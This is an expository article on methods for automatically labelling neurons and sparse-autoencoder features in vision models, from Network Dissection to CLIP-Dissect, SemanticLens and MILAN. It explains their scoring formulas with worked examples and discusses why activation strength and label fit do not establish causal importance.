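# Automatic labelling of neurons and features in vision models, and whether activation size measures importance

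## Units, activations and labels in vision models

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a class such as "pie", a caption, or a list of numbers that another program uses. To produce the output, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which anyone who has its weights can record. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers represent, and some of them track things that people have words for, such as curves, dog heads or imagery from Brazil. Since 2017, researchers have written programs that find such words automatically, and they use the words to explain why a model gave an answer and sometimes to change the answer.

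*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a part of a network that gives a single number for each input and can have a meaning of its own. That number is the unit's activation on that input. Neurons and weighted combinations of neurons are both units. A unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Its label is the word, phrase or weighted list of concepts that a person or program attaches to it.

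### From an image to activations

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. This grid is the activation map of one channel, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the ResNet family, in which each later stage halves the height and width of the maps and doubles the number of channels. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the common ResNet-50 version, lists 2,048 channels at the end of the network, each with a 7 by 7 map. The network averages each map to one number, and a final layer computes 1,000 class scores from the 2,048 averages.

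When researchers label a convolutional network, they usually treat a whole channel as one neuron, so they need to reduce each channel's activation map to one number. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take the average over positions and note that any function returning a single number would do. The choice of function can change how channels compare. Suppose a channel has the value 9.8 in one cell, where there is a small pie, and zero in the other 48. Its average is 0.2, the same as that of a channel with 0.2 in every cell, although their maxima differ by a factor of 49. In the last stage of ResNet-50, the classifier receives the average. In earlier layers, the average is only the researcher's summary, and the network goes on computing with the full map.

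The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and in the "Base" size of the model each token has 768 numbers. The model adds position information to these tokens, along with one extra token, the class token (often CLS), which starts from a learned value and corresponds to no part of the image. Twelve blocks then update all 197 tokens. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small network with 3,072 hidden neurons processes each token separately. The classification layer receives only the final class token, so a patch can influence the predicted class only through information that attention has moved into that token.

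A neuron in such a model therefore has 197 activations per image. A researcher who wants one number per image has to pool them or use the activation at a single token.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for a common element and found none. Images synthesised to excite the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Any one-word label for this neuron would be wrong for many of the images that activate it.

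The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in small networks trained on artificial data. A layer can store more patterns than it has neurons if each pattern has its own direction across several neurons and the patterns rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons and three patterns, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one pattern is present, with strength t, the reading along its own direction is t and the reading along each of the others is −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the false readings, so two neurons store three patterns without error. But if all three patterns are present equally, their directions cancel and both neurons read zero, as they would if no pattern were present.

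A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two patterns can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both patterns, even though there are no more patterns than neurons and no information is lost. In this case, as in superposition, it makes sense to look for directions in the layer instead of single neurons.

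### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that searches for those directions. It receives the activation vector x of one layer and has to rebuild it from a few entries of a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained theirs on the patch tokens of vision transformers. For one model with 768 numbers per token the dictionary had 24,576 entries, 32 times as many. In slightly simplified notation, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

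z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned in training. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching column of D is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation x̂ in proportion to its activation. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, and pushes most of them to zero.

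The sparsity penalty also shrinks the activations that remain above zero. If a single feature has a decoder direction of length one, and a is the activation that would reconstruct x best, the autoencoder minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the feature's actual activation. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, an activation that should be 3 becomes 2.5, and one that should be 0.4 becomes zero.

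Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only its reconstruction term. They tested the effect on trained autoencoders for language models by fixing which features were active and searching for activation values that improved reconstruction. The values tended to rise under L1 but showed no such bias under TopK.

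TopK has its own drawbacks. A feature that never ranks among the k largest gets no training signal and goes dead, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died without countermeasures, and 7 per cent died with them in their largest autoencoder. TopK also assigns exactly k features to every token, whether the patch shows a crowded market or blank sky. Activation size therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained, and only partly on the model under study.

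The separation also sometimes fails, especially in vision. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) scored how well features keep to a single concept in models that handle both images and text. In layer 15, the score was 0.869 for language and 0.492 for vision.

### CLIP and the shared space of images and words

To label units in bulk, a program needs a way to tell which images contain which concepts. Many methods use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N matching image-text pairs and raises the cosine similarity of each pair, which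 is the cosine of the angle between its two vectors. The step also lowers the similarity of the N² − N mismatched pairs. CLIP's batches of 32,768 produce more than a billion mismatched pairs per step.

After training, CLIP places a photograph of a pie closer to the text "a photo of a pie" than to "a photo of a dog". It can therefore classify images into categories it was not trained on. A user encodes the category names and picks the one nearest to the image. A labelling program uses the same comparison to score 50,000 unannotated photographs for "pie", then checks whether a unit's activations rise and fall with the scores. The unit can belong to any vision model because CLIP only supplies the scores, though any mistakes CLIP makes will affect them. The results are harder to interpret when CLIP's own image encoder is under study, as it often is, because the same model then provides both the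 units and the scores.

### What "large activation" can mean

Imagine a food classifier with a sparse autoencoder attached, and three features with the labels "pie", "plate" and "indoor light". Three photographs give these invented activations:

| Feature | Apple pie on a plate | Empty plates | Shop window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pie | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| plate | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| indoor light | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

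Each row of the table compares one unit's activation across images. The pie feature, for example, has a large activation on the apple pie image. Sorting a whole dataset by a unit's activation gives its top-activating images, which most labelling is based on.

Each column of the table compares several units on one image. On the apple pie image, "indoor light" has a higher activation than "pie". Stevens and colleagues rank features this way when a user highlights part of a picture. They add up each feature's activations over the chosen patches and keep the features with the largest totals. Some researchers go further and treat the summed activation of a group of features, called its activation mass, as a proxy for the group's importance.

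The last column gives each feature's average activation over the dataset. The "pie" feature has the lowest average, mostly because pies are rare. Oikarinen and colleagues review several measures, including a related statistic called the mean activation difference, which subtracts a unit's average activation on images without a concept from its average on images with it. For the concept "pie", the difference is 6 for the "pie" feature and 3 for the "indoor light" feature, so the feature with the lowest average has the largest difference.

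The claim that the pie feature "activates strongly" can therefore be true, partly true or false on the same data. The table also does not include the classifier's prediction.

### Three questions about a feature labelled "pie"

People easily confuse three questions about a unit: what makes it fire, whether its label describes that, and what the unit does to the output. Oikarinen and colleagues formally separate input from output by defining one function from the image to the unit's activation and another from that activation to the network's output, with the rest of the layer held fixed. They add that an ideal explanation would cover both functions, possibly in different words.

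To find out what makes the imagined pie feature fire, a researcher runs 50,000 photographs through the model and sorts them by how strongly they activate the feature. The strongest activations all come from pies. Waffles and wicker baskets produce weaker ones, which suggests that the lattice on the crust matters more than the pie. Editing the lattice out of a photograph would test that. Olah and colleagues do something similar when they synthesise an image to excite a neuron, and they write that this "establishes a causal link". It shows that the image causes the neuron to activate, but not what effect the activation has later in the model.

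To check whether "pie" is a good label for a feature, a researcher has to count how many of the images that activate it show pies and how many pies fail to activate it. Suppose the feature fires strongly on 100 images, 90 of which show pies, but the dataset contains 400 pies and the feature doesn't fire on the other 310. "Lattice crust" would probably be a better label. A person who looks only at the top-activating images will miss this problem because those images don't include the 310 pies.

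To measure a feature's effect on the output, the researcher has to change its activation while keeping the photograph the same. Stevens and colleagues encode the layer's activations with the autoencoder and store the difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. They then alter the chosen feature, decode, add the stored difference back, and run the rest of the model. If setting the pie feature to zero lowers the score for the class "pie", the feature was contributing to that score on that photograph.

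Observing that a feature fires on pies cannot replace this test, because a photograph of a pie causes both the firing and the classifier's answer of "pie". The two will occur together across thousands of images even if the feature has no effect on the answer. For example, suppose a vision transformer's classification layer receives only the class token, and the feature is in the patch tokens after the last block. The feature may fire on every pie and nothing else, and its label may be perfect, but setting it to zero does not change any class score.

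In earlier layers a path does exist, though the later weights may barely respond to the feature's direction. The feature might also make "tart" more likely and so make "pie" less likely. Its activations on the 50,000 photographs would be the same in all these cases. Shi and colleagues therefore sort claims about features into six levels, with the ability to decode a feature's value near the bottom. A claim that the feature drives behaviour is at the fifth level and requires an intervention.

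Measurements on a CLIP image encoder suggest that how well a feature's label fits is only loosely related to the feature's effect on the output. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored 65,536 of the encoder's features on how well a label matched their activations. They also forced each feature on while a language model connected to the encoder described a blank white image in one word, and measured how close the word came to the label. Of the 25,370 features with above-average label scores, 49 per cent also scored above average on this steering test, compared with 41 per cent of the remaining 40,166. That gap is too small to make the label a good guide to the effect. However, the cut at the average is arbitrary, and forcing a feature on over a blank image shows what it can do to the output, which may differ from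 what it does when the model sees a picture of what the label names.

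## Labels found by matching activations to known concepts

Matching methods compare a unit's activations on a set of images with where, or how clearly, each concept on a fixed list appears in those images. The concept that matches best becomes the unit's label. In 2017, researchers needed people to mark the concepts in the images by hand. Most methods now use CLIP or a similar model instead, which makes labelling fast and allows almost any word as a label.

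### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first automatic method of this kind. The researchers merged several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden. In most of its images, people outlined objects, parts and materials down to the pixel, while scenes and textures have one label for the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

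The method scores each channel as if its activation map were an attempt to outline a concept. It first finds the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the annotations and keeps the region above the threshold. Finally it compares this region with the outlines of each of 1,197 concepts, using a measure called intersection over union:

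IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of the regions)

The program adds up the intersection and the union over the whole dataset before dividing to get the intersection over union (IoU). Bau and colleagues treat a channel as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the channel with the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the dataset has 10 million pixels, so the channel's region covers 50,000 of them. Lamps cover 60,000 pixels, and 10,000 of those lie in the channel's region. Together the two regions cover 100,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.10. This is well above the 0.04 threshold, so the channel counts as a lamp detector, although 80 per cent of its region lies on other things. An overlap of about 4,200 pixels, or 8 per cent of its region, would be enough to reach 0.04.

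The threshold can also cause the opposite error. Suppose sky covers 2 million pixels and a channel fires on all of them and nowhere else. The threshold keeps only the strongest 50,000 pixels, so the IoU is 50,000 divided by 2 million, or 0.025, which is too low for the channel to be labelled a sky detector.

Bau and colleagues had human raters check their labels for AlexNet, an early convolutional network that they had trained to recognise places. The raters saw 15 images for each channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The check included only channels for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden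 has too few words for simple colours and textures. The raters saw only strong activations, so they could not tell whether a channel labelled "lamp" had missed some lamps.

*Network Dissection* also leaves most channels unlabelled. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the ResNet that scored best, only a small fraction of channels pass the 0.04 IoU threshold for any concept, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel.

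### Formulas of concepts

Some channels fail because no single word on the list fits them. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the IoU but replaced the single word with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try, so they used a beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas so far with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats.

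They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. For channel 106, the best single word is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, raises the IoU to 0.17. The channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general. Another channel has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense because all three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks.

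The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single words to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of that gain is automatic because, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, longer formulas can inflate the score by having more ways to fit the same region. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) notes that the search may also miss the best formula, because it discards any formula that scores poorly at an early step, even if adding one more concept would have given it the highest score.

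Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen channels and judged that 31 per cent joined at least some unrelated concepts. They called the other 69 per cent meaningful.

### CLIP-Dissect

The two methods above are largely limited to the concepts in Broden, because outlining a new concept in thousands of images takes a lot of work. CLIP-Dissect, Oikarinen and Weng's method, needs no annotations. It takes any set of images and any list of words, and labels a unit in three steps.

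1. CLIP encodes every image and every word. The inner product of each image vector with each word vector goes into a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per word.
2. The program runs the same images through the model under study and records one activation per image for the unit. The results form the unit's activation vector.
3. The program compares the activation vector with each column of P, and the word with the best score becomes the label.

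Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words as concepts. With 50,000 images, the matrix has a billion entries, but the program computes it once and reuses it for every unit. They labelled all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes.

The choice of comparison in the third step matters a lot. Cosine similarity between the activation vector and the column does poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit. The score that did best in their tests is soft-WPMI, a softened form of weighted pointwise mutual information. For a word t it is:

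score(t) = log ∏ [1 + m(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

The product runs over all images x, and m(x) is the probability that x belongs to the unit's set of top-activating images. The program derives p(t|x), the probability of the word given the image, from the matrix P, and p(t) is the word's probability over the whole dataset. An image contributes the factor p(t|x) when m(x) is 1 and has no effect when m(x) is 0, because its factor is then 1. The last term lowers the score of words that fit almost any image, and the constant λ controls how much.

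With invented numbers for three images and two words:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| p("pie") | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| p("food") | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The product is 0.40 × 0.60 × 1 = 0.24 for "pie" and 0.50 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.325 for "food", so "food" would score higher without the last term. With that term included, using λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "pie" scores −1.43 + 3.00 = 1.57 and "food" scores −1.12 + 1.20 = 0.08, so the more specific word scores higher.

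The unit doesn't fire on the third image, so that image doesn't affect the product, whatever it shows. Soft-WPMI would therefore apply no direct penalty for the pies that the "lattice crust" feature of the previous section misses, and would probably label the feature "pie".

The matrix also doesn't record where in an image a concept appears, so a channel that fires on the crust and one that fires on the filling can have nearly the same top images and get the same label. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method sometimes gives low-level units labels that are too high-level. They also judged the labels of 500 randomly chosen neurons and found a good match for 65.5 per cent on average.

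### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticLens, which represents each unit as a vector in CLIP's space, where a program can compare it directly with words, images or other units. The method takes a unit's top-activating images, usually 30, and crops each one to the part that activates the unit. Cropping restores some of the location information that CLIP-Dissect lacks. A CLIP-type model then encodes the crops as vectors, and their average, v, represents the unit.

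*From What to How* (2025), which uses SemanticLens to label the components of CLIP's own image encoder, gives the score of a word t as:

score(t) = cos(v, t) − cos(v, empty text)

For a given unit, the second term is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect which word ranks first. It sets a minimum fit, and Dreyer and colleagues leave the unit unlabelled if no word fits it better than an empty text does. *From What to How* also uses a separate model, Mobile-CLIP, to encode, so the model under study isn't used to label its own units, though two models of the same type may make some of the same mistakes.

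Dreyer and colleagues tried the method on a ResNet-50 that classifies 1,000 kinds of object. More than a hundred of its neurons matched "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. Some neurons relevant to the class "ox" matched none of the expected concepts. The images that activated these neurons most showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, often farmers ploughing with oxen. A method that always picks the nearest word would have given these neurons poor labels instead of showing that they matched nothing expected.

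Averaging works badly when a unit has two meanings. Suppose half of its top images show cats and the other half show cars, and the two groups have perpendicular embeddings in CLIP's space. The average then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each group, and a word for something in between could match it better than either "cat" or "car". Dreyer and colleagues therefore sort each unit's images into two clusters and measure the distance between the cluster averages. A large distance suggests that one label may not be enough.

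### Contrastive Semantic Projection

A unit's top-activating images often share more than the thing it responds to. If a neuron fires on cardboard boxes and many of the boxes contain cats, the average of the image vectors may lie closest to "cat". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026) extends SemanticLens to deal with this. For each top image, the method uses CLIP to find the most similar image in the dataset among those that activate the unit less than average. A picture of a cat in a box might be paired with one of a cat on a sofa.

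They then subtract from the top image's vector part of what it shares with its partner. Writing a for the top image's vector and b for its partner's, both of length one:

a′ = a − γ(a · b)b

The constant γ controls the strength of the subtraction. In a simplified space, "box" is the direction (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1). The image of the cat in the box has the vector (0.6, 0.8), so "cat" fits it better. The image of the cat on the sofa has the vector (0, 1). With γ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0), which keeps only the box component. With γ = 0.5, it is (0.6, 0.4), which still favours "box" but keeps half of the cat component. The unit's vector is the sum of these results over all pairs, weighted by the unit's activation on each top image.

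Bouanani and colleagues tested the method on 200 channels each from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and on 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders attached to a CLIP image encoder. The labels for all methods came from the same long list of ImageNet class names. To score a label, they generated images of it with a diffusion model and divided the unit's average activation on those images by its highest activation on the probing dataset. The table shows the average scores in per cent, with γ = 1 for Contrastive Semantic Projection.

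| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | Contrastive Semantic Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| CLIP autoencoder, TopK | 50.4 | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| CLIP autoencoder, standard penalty | 29.0 | 33.4 | 34.7 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 to 2.2 points, so the gain on ResNet-101 alone could be due to chance. The improvement over both older methods is statistically significant when units are compared one by one across all four sets. However, the researchers chose the units with the highest average activations, which favours features that fire on many images. For the autoencoders, this meant 200 of 49,152 features. A feature for something rare, like the pie feature in the previous section's table, would probably not be selected.

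The subtraction can improve a label or make it worse. One autoencoder feature had spiders in almost all of its top images, and the older methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The partner images contained insects and spiders but no webs, and the new method returned "spider web", which activated the feature much more strongly. For another feature, SemanticLens correctly found "elephant". The partner images showed other animals in the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what made the vector animal-like, and the new method's label was "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

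The same failure affected the test on skin images. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 features of a sparse autoencoder attached to WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-type model for skin lesions. They had no suitable image generator, so they measured how well each feature's activations correlated with a separate dermatology model's scores for that feature's label. When the only possible labels were eight diagnoses, Contrastive Semantic Projection scored lowest of the methods tested, at 12.2 per cent, and CLIP-Dissect scored highest, at 21.5 per cent.

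The top images and their partners were too alike, with an average similarity of 0.96. Subtracting one unit-length vector from another that similar, with γ = 1, leaves a vector only 28 per cent as long, so small accidental differences between the two photographs can decide the label. The researchers reduced γ to 0.5 and added labels that OpenAI's GPT 5.2 had proposed after comparing both sets of images. The score rose to 25.3, against 22.9 for CLIP-Dissect with the same labels, but the standard errors were more than 2 points, so this lead may be chance. The added labels let the method identify "longitudinal nail streaks" for a feature that other methods had labelled "trichoscopic close-up", a term for how the photographs were taken.

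### Linear Explanations

CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and its extension all concentrate on the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that this leaves out most of what a neuron does, because its top images account for only a small share of its effect on the output, as a later section explains. They describe a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts that should predict its activation on any image:

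s(x) = w₁p(c₁|x) + w₂p(c₂|x) + …

Here p(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x, and each weight w is the amount its concept adds to the activation. If "dog" has a weight of 2 and "pet" a weight of 1, the formula predicts an activation of 3 for an image that certainly shows a pet dog and 1 for an image that certainly shows a pet rabbit.

The probabilities come either from a dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that learned to score each text separately. Most photographs contain several concepts, and separate scoring allows a picture of a pie on a plate to have a high probability for both "pie" and "plate". In a standard classifier, the probabilities must add up to one, so they would be split between the two. Oikarinen and Weng also adjust two constants in the conversion from SigLIP's similarities to probabilities so that the results agree with known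 ImageNet labels.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng use 70 per cent of the probing images for fitting, 10 per cent for choosing concepts and 20 per cent for testing. The first step is a sparse regression over the whole concept list. It minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual activations plus a penalty on the weights, which is mostly an L1 penalty like the one in a sparse autoencoder. This pushes many weights to zero, but they could not reliably reduce the number of concepts to about five this way.

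They therefore added a greedy search. In each round, the program takes the ten concepts with the largest weights from the first step, excluding any it has already accepted or rejected. It adds each in turn to the concepts already chosen, refits the weights, and measures the correlation between predicted and actual activations on images set aside for this purpose. It keeps the best of the ten if that concept raises the correlation by at least 0.02. The search ends when no concept does so or when ten have been chosen. Neurons near the end of ResNet-50 needed 4.7 concepts on average with SigLIP, and those in the last block of a "Base" vision transformer needed 1.8.

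Because the regression uses every image, it penalises a label such as "pie" for each image of a pie that does not activate the unit. It also keeps the size of the activation, which Network Dissection and the formulas of Mu and Andreas discard by thresholding. However, a sum cannot fully express AND. If a neuron fires only on cats in boxes, a sum with positive weights for "cat" and "box" will still predict some extra activation for a cat alone.

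Bouanani and colleagues included Linear Explanations in their comparison with Contrastive Semantic Projection, and each method did better on the test closer to what it optimises. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations scored 31.0 per cent on generated images, against 34.4 for Contrastive Semantic Projection. When the researchers correlated activations with a label's presence across real photographs, Linear Explanations led by 27.6 to 24.2 per cent on average over the four sets of units. A label scores well on the first test if its generated images make the unit fire strongly, while the second test also counts photographs on which the unit fires weakly or not at all.

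### Meanings that change with activation level

Fitting a neuron's whole activation range can reveal concepts that its highest activations miss, as with neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50. Its linear explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Oikarinen and Weng divided the neuron's activations into eight equal ranges, from zero to the maximum, and counted the classes of the images in each range. Snow and skiing dominate the high ranges, while dogs and similar animals dominate the lower ones. Older methods, which look at the highest activations, found only the snow. A linear explanation can include both because it can give smaller weights to concepts that activate the neuron weakly.

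Dogs and snow may be more related here than they look, because dogs pull sleds. The counts can't show whether the neuron has two separate roles or responds weakly to dogs because they often appeared with sleds in training.

La Rosa and colleagues split each channel's activations above zero into five ranges and searched for a formula of up to three concepts to describe each range. In a ResNet-18 scene classifier, 93 per cent of the lowest ranges got a label such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37 per cent of the second-lowest and 1 per cent or less in each of the top three. An untrained network, whose activations are random, produced the same kind of label in every range, so the lowest activations seem to carry no specific concept.

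These meaningless labels also scored highest. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest activation range and 0.09 in the highest, probably because weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, and large areas overlap easily. A high IoU is therefore poor evidence for a label unless it is compared with the score a meaningless label would get on a region of the same size.

Above the lowest ranges, many channels become more specific as the activation rises. One responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. Others get unrelated labels in different ranges, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks for channel 368. When La Rosa and colleagues read the labels of 128 channels across all five ranges, they judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic, far more than the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had found at the highest activations. They stress that such judgements are subjective,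 and five labels give more chances for a mismatch than one. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that neurons look simpler than they are when judged only by the images that activate them most.

A neuron's meaning can change with its activation level, and a researcher can also mistake this for superposition. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for snow and 1 for dogs. This is a form of mixed selectivity, in which one unit responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer might find one feature for snow and another for dogs, each with cleaner images than the neuron had. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the autoencoder has undone superposition.

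That conclusion needs more evidence, because snow and dogs could both activate this neuron, at different strengths, even if the layer had more neurons than patterns. The autoencoder would separate them in either case. To show superposition, the researcher would have to look across the whole layer for interference, meaning that the reading for one pattern changes because another is present.

Comparing only the top images makes the mistake more likely. The researcher sees snow in the top images for both the neuron and the feature, but doesn't learn whether the feature still fires weakly on dogs. Sampling images from every activation range for both would show whether the autoencoder removed the mixture or only shifted it to weaker activations.

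### What a match cannot show

None of these methods tests how changing a unit's activation affects the model's output, so a good score cannot establish that the unit has a causal effect on that output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection to Network Dissection, and the objection applies equally to the later methods.

Dreyer and colleagues looked more directly at the model's output, using the class "ox". They estimated how relevant each neuron was to the prediction and found that several relevant neurons matched "palm tree", "cart" or "Indian person". They then generated images that showed these things without an ox. When an image contained only one of the three, the model's score for "ox" was almost always lower than on real ox photographs. But "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the images that contained all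 three. This shows that the model associates these surroundings with oxen. However, because the experiment changed the images rather than the neurons, the effect may have passed through neurons other than the ones they matched.

A close match between a unit and a concept also doesn't show that the network needs the unit. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones, and reversed the rotation before the next layer. The network's outputs stayed exactly the same, but the number of different concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 per cent. The result supports labelling neurons, because it shows that their directions are more meaningful than random ones, although it also shows that a network can work equally well when few of its units can be named.

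Mu and Andreas found that their scene classifier was more accurate on images that activated channels with better-fitting formulas, with a correlation of 0.31. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60, because the neurons easiest to describe tracked misleading shortcuts, such as whether the word "sleeping" appears. The fit of a label is therefore a poor guide to whether the unit helps the model to be right.

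The concept list also limits which labels a program can return. If "vertical rails" is not on the list, the program may return "fire escape" instead, with a respectable score. When Bouanani and colleagues added candidate labels that a vision-language model had written for each unit, the score of Contrastive Semantic Projection on ResNet-50 rose from 34.4 to 41.2 per cent, and 95 of the 200 channels switched to one of the new labels. This gain was larger than the method's gain over SemanticLens with the original list. But a longer list is not always better. Oikarinen and Weng got more accurate linear explanations from about 8,400 class names, Broden labels and nouns than from the 20,000 most common English words, perhaps because the common words lack some of the precise terms that describe ImageNet photographs.

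Methods without human annotations also inherit the errors of the model that supplies the concept scores. If CLIP can't distinguish two kinds of skin lesion, it will give both names nearly the same score on each image, and comparing those scores with activations can't recover the difference. Contrastive Semantic Projection depends on CLIP both to find the partner images and to choose the label. When Oikarinen and Weng fitted explanations for the same neurons using an older CLIP model instead of SigLIP to score the concepts, the correlation between predicted and actual activations fell from 0.38 to 0.32.

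## Labels written by language models from strongly activating images

A model that writes text can label a neuron with a phrase nobody thought of beforehand, such as "grass around animals", whereas a matching method can only return a word from its list. Most methods of this kind collect a unit's top-activating images and have a captioning or language model describe what the images have in common. The label therefore also depends on how well that second model describes pictures.

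### A captioner trained on human descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, an early method of this kind. MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. A captioning network then describes what the marked regions have in common. Newer methods have replaced the captioning network with general-purpose models but kept much of MILAN's design.

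Existing caption datasets describe one image at a time, so the researchers had to make their own. They showed crowd workers the marked images for about 20,000 units from seven vision models, and three workers described each unit. The researchers then trained the captioner on these 60,000 descriptions.

People often write something true but vague. One neuron in AlexNet responds to text on screens, and the human description was simply "text". To get more specific labels, MILAN scores each candidate description d for a neuron's set of marked images E as follows:

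score(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would write d about these images, p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any neuron, and λ is 0.2. As in CLIP-Dissect's soft-WPMI, the last term lowers the score of descriptions that would suit many neurons, so "text on screens" can score higher than "text".

MILAN's descriptions were closer to the human ones than Network Dissection's labels were. But Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that such comparisons mean little. When they gave every neuron of a ResNet-152 the label "depictions", that label was on average more similar to the human descriptions than the labels from MILAN or the other two methods they tested. They suspect that the human descriptions are too inconsistent with each other to serve as a standard.

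### Deleting neurons that respond to text

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the labels were useful. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test images with a random class name in the corner and 69.9 per cent on images without misleading text.

The researchers examined 1,024 units, 300 of which had a MILAN description containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each of these 300 individually and measured how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images. Then they deleted them one after another, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the text. When they ranked all the units in the same way, ignoring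 the labels, the gain was less than one point.

The labels therefore helped to locate harmful units, although the causal evidence came from the deletions. The gain of 4.9 points is somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the misleading test images to decide when to stop. When they chose the stopping point without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

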